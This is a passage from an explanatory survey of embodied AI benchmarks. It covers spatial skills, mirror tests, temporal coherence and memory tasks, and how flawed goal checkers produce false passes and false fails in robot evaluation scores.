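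| Model | Perception (F1 score) | Alignment | Navigation | Planning | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 84.0 | 64.2% | 63.2% | 72.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 45.1% | 41.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 79.6 | 39.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4 | 12.7% | 61.1% | 37.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 7.5% | 50.0% | 58.6% | 0.7% |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's listed facts that were right with the share of the true facts that it listed. All 15 models scored between 67 and 84 on perception, but their alignment rates ranged from 4% to 64%. A test of perception alone would make GPT-4o and GPT-o3 look fairly similar.

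Alignment takes only a simple calculation. The image is 640 pixels wide, and if its 90-degree field of view is horizontal, an object 160 pixels to the right of centre is arctan(160/320), or about 27 degrees, to the right. A rough guess followed by a correction or two would also work. Many of the models could describe where an object was but could not convert that into an angle, or could not correct the angle after seeing the result.

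Weaknesses in alignment and navigation compound in search tasks, which require both. If the two skills were independent, GPT-o3 would manage both about 41% of the time and Claude 4 Opus about 21%. Their actual search success rates were lower, at 35% and 5%, partly because the agent must first find an object that may be out of view.

Peng and colleagues then reversed the ablation, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet one skill at a time. An accurate text description of each image brought no significant improvement. A "look at" command that centred the target helped most with search, while teleporting to visible objects and a ready-made list of subtasks helped most with the other hard tasks. Reasoning at length before each action improved perception and planning in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus but lowered their success on alignment and navigation. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the order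 of difficulty is probably more useful today than the percentages.

### Finding a seat and sitting on it

Most household simulators give the agent little more than a moving camera, so they barely test whether it can track where its own body is. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Meta, gives vision-language models a simulated human body. Every half second, the model chooses one simple movement and its size, such as walking a short distance, turning by some angle or sitting down at a certain height. A motion generator produces the movement, and the simulator applies collisions and gravity but keeps the body balanced. Failures therefore come mostly from bad choices rather than poor motor control.

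The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. The agent has to find an object of a given type and stop within 20 centimetres of it. In 597 of the episodes, the object is a bed, a couch or a toilet, and the agent must also sit on it. Gemini 3.1, the best of nine models, found the target in 64.9% of episodes, reached it in 42.4% and sat on it in 16.8% of those that required sitting. GPT-5.5's rates were 55.1%, 13.9% and 3.4%.

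In the search stage, agents more often failed to bring the target into view than to recognise it. Gemini 3.1 had the target in view in 69.9% of episodes and mentioned it in nearly all of those. Across all nine models, 38% of the episodes in which the agent never found the target failed because it explored without bringing the target into view, and another 10% because its body came close to the target but its camera never faced it.

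After finding the target, agents failed to reach it in 3,706 episodes. In 20% of these, the agent had arrived but kept walking. In 14%, it was stuck against an obstacle and kept issuing commands to move forward. In 30%, it stopped too far away but treated the target as reached.

Agents reached a seat and stopped there in 726 episodes, but failed to sit on it in 513 of them. In 58% of these failures, the agent sat down where it stood and its pelvis touched nothing. In 14% it landed on the wrong surface, in 9% it sat correctly and then moved off, and in the remaining 19% it never tried to sit. Among the failures in which the agent tried to sit, its pelvis touched nothing in about 72%.

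Sitting is a good test of body position because the agent must turn its back on the seat and can no longer see it. The agent then has to rely on its record of where it stood and how far it turned. Before certain movements, Li and colleagues' HumanCLAW makes a second model call, the verifier, using a short prompt with the current image and a few questions, such as whether the seat would be directly behind the body after the turn. In 100 episodes with Gemma-4-31B, removing the verifier lowered the rate of reaching the target from 27% to 2% and the rate of sitting from 18.9% to zero. In the symbolic planning tasks described earlier, a second model that reviewed each action made no difference, but unlike HumanCLAW's verifier, it had no way to check the state.

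### Reflections

Mirrors can test whether an agent knows where an object is, not just whether it can recognise it. A reflected mug looks like a mug, but there is nothing to grasp where it appears to be. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (November 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues added mirrors to eight RoboDojo tasks without changing the instructions, starting positions or success checks. They placed one upright mirror beside the workspace, two at right angles, or a reflective surface on the table.

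| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |

Astra had only 40 episodes in each condition, so its drop with one mirror amounts to a single episode. The other policies, which learned from robot data, had 120 each and did far worse. Liu and colleagues caution against ranking the policies because their time and step budgets differed, but it is fair to compare how far each one fell from its own baseline.

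An upright mirror is also an obstacle, and this complicates the results. For two of the policies, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with plain panels of the same shape. Their paired counts of failures make it possible to work out the success rate with the panels:

| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Plain panel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
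| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one mirror, most of the drop in performance came from the presence of a panel, and the reflection itself accounted for only 4 to 8 percentage points. An unfamiliar wall beside the workspace is apparently enough to make a trained policy fail, so the paper's emphasis on mirrors somewhat overstates the effect of a single one. With two mirrors, the reflection lowered performance by 19 to 33 points, which is the study's best evidence that reflections mislead these policies.

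The mirrored table changes how the surface looks without adding an obstacle, and it has no plain control. On three tasks that required grasping, VPP2's success fell from 97.8% to 4.4% with the mirror, and in 95.6% of episodes it closed its gripper and lifted with no target inside. Astra succeeded 33% of the time on these tasks with and without the mirror, but its empty grasps rose from two episodes in 15 to four. That difference may be too small to be real, but the success rate alone would not have shown it.

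Trials on a physical robot followed the same pattern. π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% without a mirror to 52.5% with an upright one and 27.5% with a mirrored table.

### Missing sensors and clumsy interfaces

Some of these failures may reflect the test more than the model. People sitting down can feel the seat and know where their legs are without looking, but HumanCLAW's agents get only a forward camera image and a written history. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may lack an input, such as a contact or body-position signal, rather than an ability. The distance threshold also affects scores. When they allowed agents to stop within a metre of the target instead of 20 centimetres, Gemini 3.1's rate of reaching it rose from 42.4% to 52.5%.

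Other results support the same conclusion. Adding a drawn hand doubled one model's score in AsgardBench, and a "look at" command improved search in NativeEmbodied. A harness that supplied estimated depth, among other things, raised GPT-6 Astra's RoboDojo score. A person steering by typing angles would also be slow and awkward, at least at first.

Missing visual information explains only some of these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little from a correct description of every image, so the lack of such information was not what held it back. Some agents in HumanCLAW walked into obstacles that had been in plain view for several frames. The verifier used the same camera and no added sensors, so the images held useful information that the main model had failed to act on. In RoboFollow, the cameras showed the swapped objects clearly. Extra sensors can also introduce errors. Depth cameras, for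 instance, are unreliable on reflective surfaces, so adding them would not fully solve the problem with mirrors.

*Embodied4C* (2025) tested vision-language models on cars, drones and robot arms with changing sets of sensors, and found that spatial and temporal reasoning was the main bottleneck throughout. This is weak evidence against the reply, because varying the sensors does not necessarily give an agent the one it lacks.

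How much the objection matters depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a kitchen robot needs to know whether the whole system works, and a robot that misses the chair because it has no sense of touch has still failed. But HumanCLAW doesn't establish the stronger claim that vision-language models lack a sense of their own body. Researchers could test that claim by reporting contact and posture in the prompt and running the same episodes again. If the agents then stopped trying to sit where nothing supported them, the interface would have been responsible for most of the 58%.

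## Testing temporal coherence

An agent can find every object, judge every distance correctly and still wash the same mug twice. Temporal coherence means keeping actions consistent over time, in the right order and with a correct record of what has happened. It has five parts, and the mug task can go wrong in each:

- Remembering what it has seen: the agent finds one cupboard full, and ten actions later it opens the same cupboard to look for space.
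- Tracking what has changed: it turns on the tap, washes the mug, and plans the rest of the task as though the tap were off.
- Ordering actions: it puts the dirty mug in the cupboard and only then picks up the sponge.
- Noticing failure: the mug slips out of the gripper on the way to the cupboard, and the agent lowers an empty hand onto the shelf and closes the door.
- Keeping finished steps finished: it reaches back in to straighten the clean mug and knocks it to the floor.

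A success rate doesn't distinguish these errors, and it can miss them altogether. Suppose the agent puts the clean mug in the cupboard but, before closing the door, takes it out and washes it again because it has no record of the first wash. The episode takes 20 actions instead of 11, but it still passes if the checker reads only the final state and the limit is 24 steps.

The log of the episode does show the problem. Nine of the 20 actions repeat an earlier one, and a goal that was already true became false. That second fact gives a simple count:

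undone subgoals = the number of times an action turns a goal predicate from true to false

In this example the agent undoes one goal predicate, "the mug is in the cupboard", so the count is one. The count should include only goal predicates, because a correct plan also undoes other predicates, such as when it closes the cupboard after opening it. An agent may still have to undo a goal predicate, for instance by taking the mug out to fit a large bowl behind it, so the count is most useful when compared with that of a good solution to the same task. Repeated actions need similar care, since a second pull on a stuck drawer is a sensible retry. Out-of-order actions are easier to count, because a validator can flag any action whose preconditions don't hold yet.

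Comparing success rates on short and long tasks is a cruder measure, but it needs no log. If an agent finishes 80% of five-step tasks and its steps succeed independently at a constant rate, it should finish about 41% of twenty-step tasks (0.8⁴). A result near 41% suggests that the longer tasks are harder only because they have more steps. A much lower result, such as 10%, suggests that the agent's performance declines during the task, though the longer tasks may instead contain harder steps.

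Researchers can also ask the agent about its own trajectory, for example which drawers it has opened. In the household tests by Jiang and colleagues, answering such questions correctly was almost unrelated to finishing the task. A task that depends on the answer may be a better test.

### When a task needs memory

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Mem*, do this with nine simulated household tasks. In one, the robot searches drawers for a red cube and then presses a button once for every drawer it checked. They also give a definition that separates memory from length. A decision needs memory if two possible histories, h and h′, satisfy:

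o(h) = o(h′) and G(h) ∩ G(h′) = ∅

- o(h) is what the agent currently observes after history h.
- G(h) is the set of acceptable decisions after that history.

A decision requires memory when two situations look the same but have no right answer in common. For instance, suppose a robot makes two cups of coffee, sweetens one and must then choose the sweet one. Once the sugar has dissolved, the cups look identical, so the robot has to remember which one it sweetened. By this definition, much of the mug task needs no memory, however many steps it has, because the robot can see whether a mug is dirty. It does need memory to know which closed cupboard was full.

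In the coffee task, the robot may sweeten either cup, so the checker records which cup received the sugar and tests whether the robot later picks that one. Chen and colleagues also report the average success rate over each task's stages, which shows how far the robot got when it failed a task.

π0.5 succeeded in 16.2% of episodes. A version with added memory reached 24.2%. In that version, a small vision-language model keeps written notes on objects and on progress, and uses them to choose the next subgoal for π0.5. Most of the gain came on tasks with hidden properties, such as the sugar. Results were inconsistent on counting and on returning to an unfinished job, such as turning off a stove after inspecting some drawers. The second version also gave π0.5 extra information about the scene's geometry, so the 8-point gain isn't a clean measure of what the notes contributed.

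General-purpose models do far better on RoboMME, a table-top memory test whose 16 tasks include counting repetitions, following hidden objects and copying a demonstrated motion. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) kept the whole episode in GPT-6 Astra's context and let it choose every gripper position. It succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes without RoboMME training, while the best policy on the public leaderboard, trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, scored 60.8%. People scored 90.5%, but they chose from ready-made skills, so the comparison is loose.

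These episodes are short, with a limit of 1,300 control steps (about 65 seconds of motion) and a median of eight model calls. The result shows that Astra can use a record of about a minute when the harness keeps all of it, but it is little evidence of how Astra would perform over longer periods, such as an afternoon of housework.

An agent can fail a task that requires memory for other reasons. Of Astra's 63 failures, 25 came from declaring the task complete too early. Another 23 came from a task in which the robot must press a button to stop a moving cube at a specified arrival, such as its second. In 12 of these, the gripper touched the button while Astra was still moving into position, and in the other 11 Astra pressed it too late. Each time, Astra named the arrival it was waiting for, but Jedlicki and colleagues did not check whether its count was right, so they can't rule out counting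 errors.

The harness may also have left out the evidence the model needed to remember. In a version of the test where Astra chose skills, it scored 77.8% with one image for every 1.5 seconds of simulated time. With more frequent images and a corrected prompt on some tasks, it scored 92.3%. GPT-4o barely changed (30.8% and 31.9%), so more frequent images don't help every model. In *Memory before Goal* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots, the right action depends on a brief cue that disappeared 13.5 to 22.5 seconds earlier. The shortest cues take up 0.8% of an episode, and episodes average 23 seconds, so such a cue lasts roughly a fifth of a second. A harness that sampled one image every 1.5 seconds would usually miss it, and the model would seem to have forgotten a cue it never saw.

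### Putting a recording back in order

Tracking what has changed is the easiest part of temporal coherence to test without a robot. In *ENACT*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took one first-person recording of each of 29 simulated household activities and turned the recordings into 8,972 ordering questions. They kept the frames at which something changed, such as a hand grasping a drill or a fridge opening, and used 3 to 10 of these frames in each question.

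There are two kinds of question. In forward world modelling, the model receives the first image and the correct list of changes, and has to put the shuffled later images in order. In inverse world modelling, it receives the images in order and has to put the shuffled changes in order. The table shows pairwise accuracy, the share of individual transitions the model got right.

| | 3 frames | 6 frames | 10 frames |
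|---|---|---|---|
| Forward: people | 93.6% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Forward: GPT-5 | 84.6% | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| Forward: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 60.8% | 37.0% |
| Forward: Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.7% | 30.5% | 20.2% |
| Inverse: people | 92.1% | 94.3% | 96.3% |
| Inverse: GPT-5 | 86.3% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Inverse: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9% | 70.0% | 56.6% |
| Inverse: Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3% | 43.1% | 28.5% |

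The best models scored close to people at three frames but far below them at ten. On the stricter measure, which requires the whole order to be right, many models scored almost zero at eight frames or more. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Some of the models' decline on longer sequences occurs because random guesses are less likely to be right. With n items to sort and only one order that fits, a random answer gets an average of 2/n² of the transitions right in the forward test and 1/n in the inverse test. Both figures are 50% at three frames, where n is 2, but they fall to 2.5% and 11% at ten frames, where n is 9. Actual chance levels are somewhat higher because the checker accepts any order consistent with the question. People did as well on ten frames as on three, so the decline also reflects a real weakness in the models.

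The same arithmetic weakens Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the higher inverse scores as a sign that models are better at explaining past changes in words than at imagining future ones. Swapping two neighbouring images in the middle of a sequence makes three transitions wrong, while swapping two neighbouring changes makes only two wrong, so the forward test penalises a similar slip more heavily. This fits GPT-5's scores on the two tests, which differ by less than 2 points at three frames and by more than 8 at ten. The interpretation may still be right, but the whole-order scores are a fairer basis for it.

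In the error analysis, GPT-5 seldom confused one object with another. About 81% of its forward errors and 84% of its inverse errors were changes it missed or changes that never happened. An agent with this weakness would lose track of the sponge or act as if it had already turned off the tap when it had not. Models also confused the robot's hands. In the forward test, GPT-5 mini attributed 9.4% of left-hand changes to the right hand, twice the rate of the opposite mistake.

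ENACT is itself a static test built on recordings, so the model never has to deal with its own mistakes. All the images are in the prompt at once, so the model also doesn't have to remember anything that has left its view. The test covers state tracking and ordering, but it can't show whether an agent would notice a dropped mug or leave a finished step alone.

### Long tasks, one model, very different scores

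GPT-6 Astra does better on some long tasks than on others, so length alone doesn't determine difficulty. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tests Astra on twelve benchmarks, three of which consist of long tasks. Cai and colleagues gave Astra notes from demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard step limit | Extended limit | Best earlier published result |
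|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Table-top chains of 9 to 16 skills | 82.2% | 98.9% | 44.0% |
| BEHAVIOR | Full-length household activities | 37.0% | not run | 14.8% |
| LHPR-VLN | Navigation with several destinations | 21.1% | 28.9% | 5.3% |

Astra mostly needed more steps on LIBERO-Ultra-Long. At the standard limit, it had completed an average of 95.7% of each chain in an unbroken correct sequence. Successful episodes count as 100%, so the failed ones must have averaged about 76%, and nearly all of them finished when given more steps. Extra steps helped much less on LHPR-VLN. In the extended run, the score was already 25.4% at the standard limit and rose to 28.9%, so the extension added only 3.5 points. The 21.1% figure comes from a separate run. Cai and colleagues didn't extend BEHAVIOR because its standard limit was already long.

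One difference is that LIBERO-Ultra-Long gives the agent feedback on the ordered skills and on object positions, so Astra had less to remember and track. That can't be the whole explanation, because RoboDojo withholds object positions and all feedback from the checker, and Astra's score on its long-horizon group still rose from 20% to 90% with extra steps. Those tasks also take place at a table, in view of a fixed camera.

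This makes the size of the environment a better candidate. An agent that loses track at a table can look again and see most of what it needs, but in a building it has to know where to go before it can look. In LHPR-VLN, an agent may get stuck on the way to an intermediate destination, lose its plan and wander. Household tasks also have more steps, such as opening a container, that must succeed before the agent can continue, so one unsolved subtask can use up the whole budget. The study didn't vary these factors separately, and the tasks also differ in how hard the individual movements are. Running LIBERO-Ultra-Long without its feedback would at least show how much the feedback contributes.

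The study tests ordering more clearly with a related benchmark, LIBERO-Long++, which has six two-part tasks, such as turning on a stove and then placing a moka pot, and reverses the order of each. π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time in the original order and never in the reversed one, while Astra scored 98.3% and 96.7%, respectively. π0.5 had apparently learned each sequence as a single routine, which looks like good ordering if only the original order is tested.

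Astra more often fails at the last two parts of temporal coherence. In a RoboDojo task, it stored a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand, but then returned to adjust one earcup and pulled the headband off the stand. It ran out of steps before hanging the headphones up again. With the extra steps, Astra completed more parts of this task but never had them all complete at once. Its average partial credit over five attempts rose from 8 to 40 out of 100, while its success rate stayed at zero.

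The agent had done both things the instruction asked for, but it had no reliable way to tell that it was finished. The same uncertainty can make an agent stop too early. When Astra had to hang mugs on pegs, it took the overlap of a handle and a peg in the head camera's image as proof that a mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table.

Cai and colleagues conclude that agents should recheck conditions they established earlier. The symbolic planning tests showed that agents seldom do so by default. But in the headphones case, the agent did return to a finished step and undid it by touching it. Rechecking is safest when the agent only has to look, ideally from an angle that settles the question. For the mugs, that would be a view that shows whether the handle is on the peg or only overlaps it in the image.

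### Notes and stored views outside the model

A harness can take over some of this work by storing notes, maps or images that the model consults later. This memory differs from the model's context, which holds the recent conversation, although the harness also decides what goes into the context. Harness memory is most useful in places the agent can't see in a single view.

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026), a Stanford project, uses GPT-6 Astra to guide a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen, with Astra choosing where it goes. The system saves camera images, laser scans and the robot's positions, and Astra uses them to build a simulated copy of the room. When a person later gives an instruction, Astra consults this record and calls ready-made skills for walking, picking up and placing objects, and opening drawers. Each skill returns its outcome, so Astra can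 change its next decision after a failure.

In one demonstration, a person asks the robot to fetch medicine they forgot, which is out of sight in a drawer. HomeBody finds the right drawer from its stored images, hands over the medicine and then throws away a spoiled carton. In another, the robot gathers coffee bags and discards cartons over several trips across the room, using its memory and the skill reports to keep track of what remains. Both tasks require a record of things out of view. The demonstrations show that the system can work in one kitchen, but not how often it works or how well Astra would do without the stored views.

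As with added tools, a score from such a system reflects the whole system. GPT-6 Astra's results also vary widely with what context the harness keeps. When Zhang and colleagues gave it images from only the last two turns, it completed 38.7% of RoboDojo's memory tasks. Cai and colleagues kept the full history of each episode and added notes from demonstrations, and Astra completed 70.0% within the standard step limit, although on only 30 episodes. On RoboMME, Astra scored 92.1% with the whole episode in its context, while another team's system, in which Astra planned for a trained policy, scored 79.1%. Jedlicki and colleagues warn that such gaps can't be credited to any single design choice.

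To learn about the model itself, researchers have to hold the memory fixed and change the model, or the reverse. HomeBody would suit this well, because Huh and colleagues designed its model to be replaceable. But Astra chose the viewpoints and built the simulated kitchen itself, so the memory's quality depends partly on the model. Swapping records between two models would separate skill at keeping records from skill at using them.

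Stored memory also introduces a new kind of error, since a saved image of medicine in a drawer becomes outdated when someone moves the medicine. A test could check for this by moving one object between the exploration and the task. An agent that relies entirely on its record would go to the old place, and the test would show whether it then notices the change, searches elsewhere and corrects the record.

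## How success is checked, and where the check goes wrong

Every success rate depends on a goal checker, which is usually a few lines of hand-written code. A mistake in those lines affects the results of every model tested.

### From instruction to verdict

Someone writing a checker for "put a washed mug in the cupboard" might express the goal as four predicates:

Clean(mug) ∧ In(mug, cupboard) ∧ Off(tap) ∧ Closed(cupboard)

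The symbol ∧ means "and", so the task succeeds only if all four are true. The checker reaches its verdict in three steps:

1. It measures the scene. The simulator stores the position of every object, the angle of the cupboard door, and a flag for whether the mug is dirty.
2. It turns the measurements into true-or-false values. "In" might be true when the centre of the mug lies inside the cupboard, and "Closed" when the door is within five degrees of shut.
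3. It decides when the verdict counts. Some checkers run after every action and end the episode at the first yes, while others run once, when the agent stops.

The instruction doesn't specify any of these details, or even which mug to use. If the goal is for some mug to be clean and in the cupboard, a kitchen that starts with a clean mug there passes before the agent has moved. Something similar happened in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found that the counter an object had to leave and the counter it had to reach could be the same, in which case the task was complete at the start.

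### From verdicts to scores

Here are four episodes of the mug task, scored with the checker above in three common ways.

| Episode | Predicates true at the end | Full success | Share of conditions met | Actions | Success weighted by path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the eleven steps | All four | 1 | 100% | 11 | 1.00 |
| Washes the mug twice | All four | 1 | 100% | 20 | 0.55 |
| Leaves the tap running | All but Off(tap) | 0 | 75% | 10 | 0 |
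| Does nothing | Off(tap), Closed(cupboard) | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 50% | 81% | | 0.39 |

Full success is all or nothing. The share of conditions met gives partial credit, which BEHAVIOR, the benchmark of full-length household activities, also reports. The last column uses a formula that Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed for navigation in 2018:

success weighted by path length = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

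- N is the number of episodes.
- Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it did not.
- ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest known solution, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's own path. Navigation benchmarks measure both in metres, but counting actions works the same way.

The agent that washed the mug twice gets 11/20, or 0.55. The maximum in the denominator stops an agent from scoring above 1 if it finds a shorter route than the reference.

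Partial credit can be misleading. An agent that does nothing meets half the conditions, because the tap was off and the cupboard shut to begin with. Counting only progress fixes this. The score becomes (k − k₀)/(n − k₀), where k of the n conditions hold at the end and k₀ held at the start. Doing nothing then scores 0%, and leaving the tap running scores 50%. Path weighting has a different fault because it penalises care. If an agent reopens the cupboard to check that the mug is standing safely, then closes it again, it uses 13 actions and its score drops to 0.85.

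### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when the predicates hold but the robot did not do the task as intended. A false fail occurs when the robot did the task in a way the checker's author had not foreseen. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, searched for both in 142 tasks from three simulated robot benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo.

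Such errors survive because developers tend to test a checker on expert demonstrations, which show only that the checker accepts one correct route. An agent that stops halfway or finds another route reaches states that the developers never tested. To find these states, Song and colleagues had a language model write down what each instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code accepts. Where the two differed, the model proposed up to four situations the checker might misjudge, built each one in the simulator and ran the original checker on it. A vision-language model that never saw the code then judged pictures of the scene from several cameras.

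Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict. After the visual review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained, and two people independently confirmed all of them. The defects affected 49 of the 142 tasks, and the real number is probably higher because the search stopped at four guesses per task. Song and colleagues sort the defects into five causes.

| Cause | In the mug task | A recorded example | False passes | False fails |
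|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | The checker tests only where the mug is, so a dirty one passes | "Shake bottle" passes once the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | The handle must point left | The digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
| Indirect signal | The checker reads the command to open the gripper and ignores the fingers | A computer mouse counts as placed while the gripper holds it 21 cm above its stand | 10 | 6 |
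| Loose geometry | A mug on the cupboard's sill counts as inside | A straw across the rim of a cup counts as in the cup | 10 | 0 |
| Verdict too early | The mug counts while it is tipping off the shelf | A stack of three blocks passes while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |

Faulty checkers don't always inflate simulated scores. RoboCasa365 had 17 false passes and 1 false fail, and RoboTwin 2.0 had 20 and 11, but RoboDojo had 3 and 9. RoboDojo is the source of many GPT-6 Astra results, and its checker seems to be stricter than its instructions.

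Sometimes the fault is in the instruction, which leaves out a condition that the checker tests. In one RoboTwin task, the instruction is to grab a red block with the left arm, but the checker also requires the robot to pass the block to the other arm and put it on a pad. In Bench2Dex, a set of two-handed tasks for robot hands, the agent has to put three condiments into a box, and the checker fails it unless the soy sauce and vinegar bottles stand upright. Benchmark designers can fix this kind of mismatch by rewording the instruction or dropping the condition.

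The worst case of a success check going wrong in *Faster and Better?* comes from LIBERO-PRO. This benchmark changes the objects, layouts and instructions of an older one to test whether robot policies have memorised it. In one task the goal was changed to having the stove off, but a bug left the old instruction, "turn on the stove", in place, so a policy that obeyed it failed. Repairing LIBERO-PRO's bugs raised the success rate of the vision-language-action model π0.5 on one group of changed tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%, so the original score was poor evidence that the model ignores new instructions.

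### Tolerances and damage

How much error a checker allows can change which system looks better. Chen and colleagues compared π0.5 with faster versions of itself that skip part of the computation. In a scanning task, when the checker allowed a sideways error of 25 millimetres, the original policy succeeded 31% of the time and one of the fast versions 36%. At 50 millimetres, the original succeeded 58% of the time and the fast version 50%. The original policy was apparently no better at hitting the narrow target, but its misses were smaller. Reporting success at several tolerances, rather than just one, would show this difference.

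Some checks are unintentionally strict. RoboTwin counts a gripper as open only if the last command was above 0.8 on a scale from closed to open. In one task, a robot that sets a cup on its coaster, sends a command of 0.7 and moves its arm away fails unless it then sends a command above 0.8. In another, the checker rejects a stapler that is on its mat but rotated by five degrees, although the instruction doesn't specify an angle.

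*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, states its thresholds for success. To make pour-over coffee, the robot must get at least 150 ml of water through the dripper and spill at most 5%. To water plants, it must give every pot at least 60 ml and spill at most 20%. An object counts as placed only after the robot takes its hands away, and partial progress earns partial credit.

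The spill limits also address damage, which most goal predicates leave out. An agent that breaks a plate while reaching into the cupboard still passes the mug task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes such an episode in a simulated apartment, where GPT-6 Astra was tidying a desk. While its gripper moved a book, its arm knocked other things to the floor and its elbow pushed the monitor out of place. A check of the book's final position would not have detected these problems.

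Adding a condition to the success check for each kind of damage is slow, and forbidding every change the instruction did not ask for is too strict. That rule would fail an agent for moving a kettle aside to reach the mug, which most people would want it to do.

### When the checker looks

In BEHAVIOR-1K, the current version of BEHAVIOR, the goal of the "cook bacon" activity requires every slice to be cooked and sets a condition on the fridge door. The checker tests the goal at every step and ends the episode the first time it is met. Food counts as cooked once its temperature has passed a threshold, so a burned slice still counts. The goal doesn't require the agent to turn off the stove.

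The GPT-6 Astra study bases this argument on how the goal is written and does not report how many episodes passed with burned food. The flaw probably matters less often than it first appears, because an agent that cooks all the slices together passes before any can burn. It matters when something delays the pass, for instance when the first slices burn while the agent is still fetching the rest.

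Ending the episode as soon as the checker reports success also creates false passes from states that do not last. In RoboTwin's block-stacking task, the checker allows each block to overhang slightly, and these overhangs add up over the stack. The stack is falling within 60 milliseconds of the verdict, but the benchmark has already recorded a success. In ten other RoboTwin defects, the checker credited a placement while the object was still in the gripper. When Song and colleagues continued those ten scenes, with the gripper opening as commanded, the object ended up in the right place every time, but the checker would have given the same credit to a robot that froze before letting go.

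Waiting until the agent stops has the opposite problem, since the agent can spoil work it has already finished. In a case Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol completed a block tower but kept adjusting it until the attempt failed. A checker that ended the attempt as soon as the tower was complete would have recorded a success. The stricter verdict is arguably the right one, because someone who wants a tower needs it to be there afterwards, and a robot in a home has no checker to signal when it can stop. Because the two rules measure different things, a score means little unless the benchmark specifies which one it used.

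### How far the errors move the scores

Song and colleagues repaired the 61 defects and then scored the same episodes of published robot policies with both versions of each checker. These are six of the fifteen policy results they tabulate:

| Benchmark | Policy | Original checker | Repaired checker | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, all 50 tasks | LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% |
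| RoboTwin 2.0, all 50 tasks | π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365, 13 faulty tasks | GR00T N1.5 | 41.2% | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| RoboCasa365, 13 faulty tasks | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo, 11 faulty tasks | Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
| RoboDojo, 11 faulty tasks | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

VPP's 9-point gain was measured only on tasks that the audit had already found faulty, with ten episodes each. If RoboDojo's other tasks are sound and all of its roughly 42 tasks count equally, the gain is between 2 and 3 points on the whole benchmark. The ranking of the policies did not change on any of the three benchmarks.

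Errors on some individual tasks are much larger than the averages. In "click bell", the simulator reports contact when the gripper is up to two centimetres from the bell, so a robot can pass without touching it. With the repaired checker, the policy X-VLA's success rate on this task fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5's fell to zero, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. Such errors matter more for studies of particular skills than for comparisons of overall scores.

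Chen and colleagues found reversed rankings. In a task that requires putting a shoe on a mat, the checker accepted only one direction for the toe. When they also allowed the opposite direction, the original π0.5 rose from 65% to 74% and one of its faster versions from 68% to 69%, which moved the original from last place to first. Rankings were especially likely to reverse here because the systems are near-copies of one another and the audit began with tasks that had suspicious results. The gaps are also small. The scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 episodes each, and chance could produce a 5-point difference with that many episodes.

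Together, the two audits suggest that checker errors seldom overturn a large difference between systems but can easily create or erase a small one. Neither audit covers BEHAVIOR or ALFRED. Household benchmarks in which the agent only names skills probably have fewer problems with geometry and grippers, because the simulator itself sets a flag when, for example, a mug becomes clean. But missing conditions and unstated requirements can affect them just as much.

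### Checking the whole episode

Checking only the final state misses some faults. For example, an agent asked to put an apple on a plate may put it on a dirty plate and wipe the plate afterwards. The checker passes the run because the apple ends up on a clean plate.

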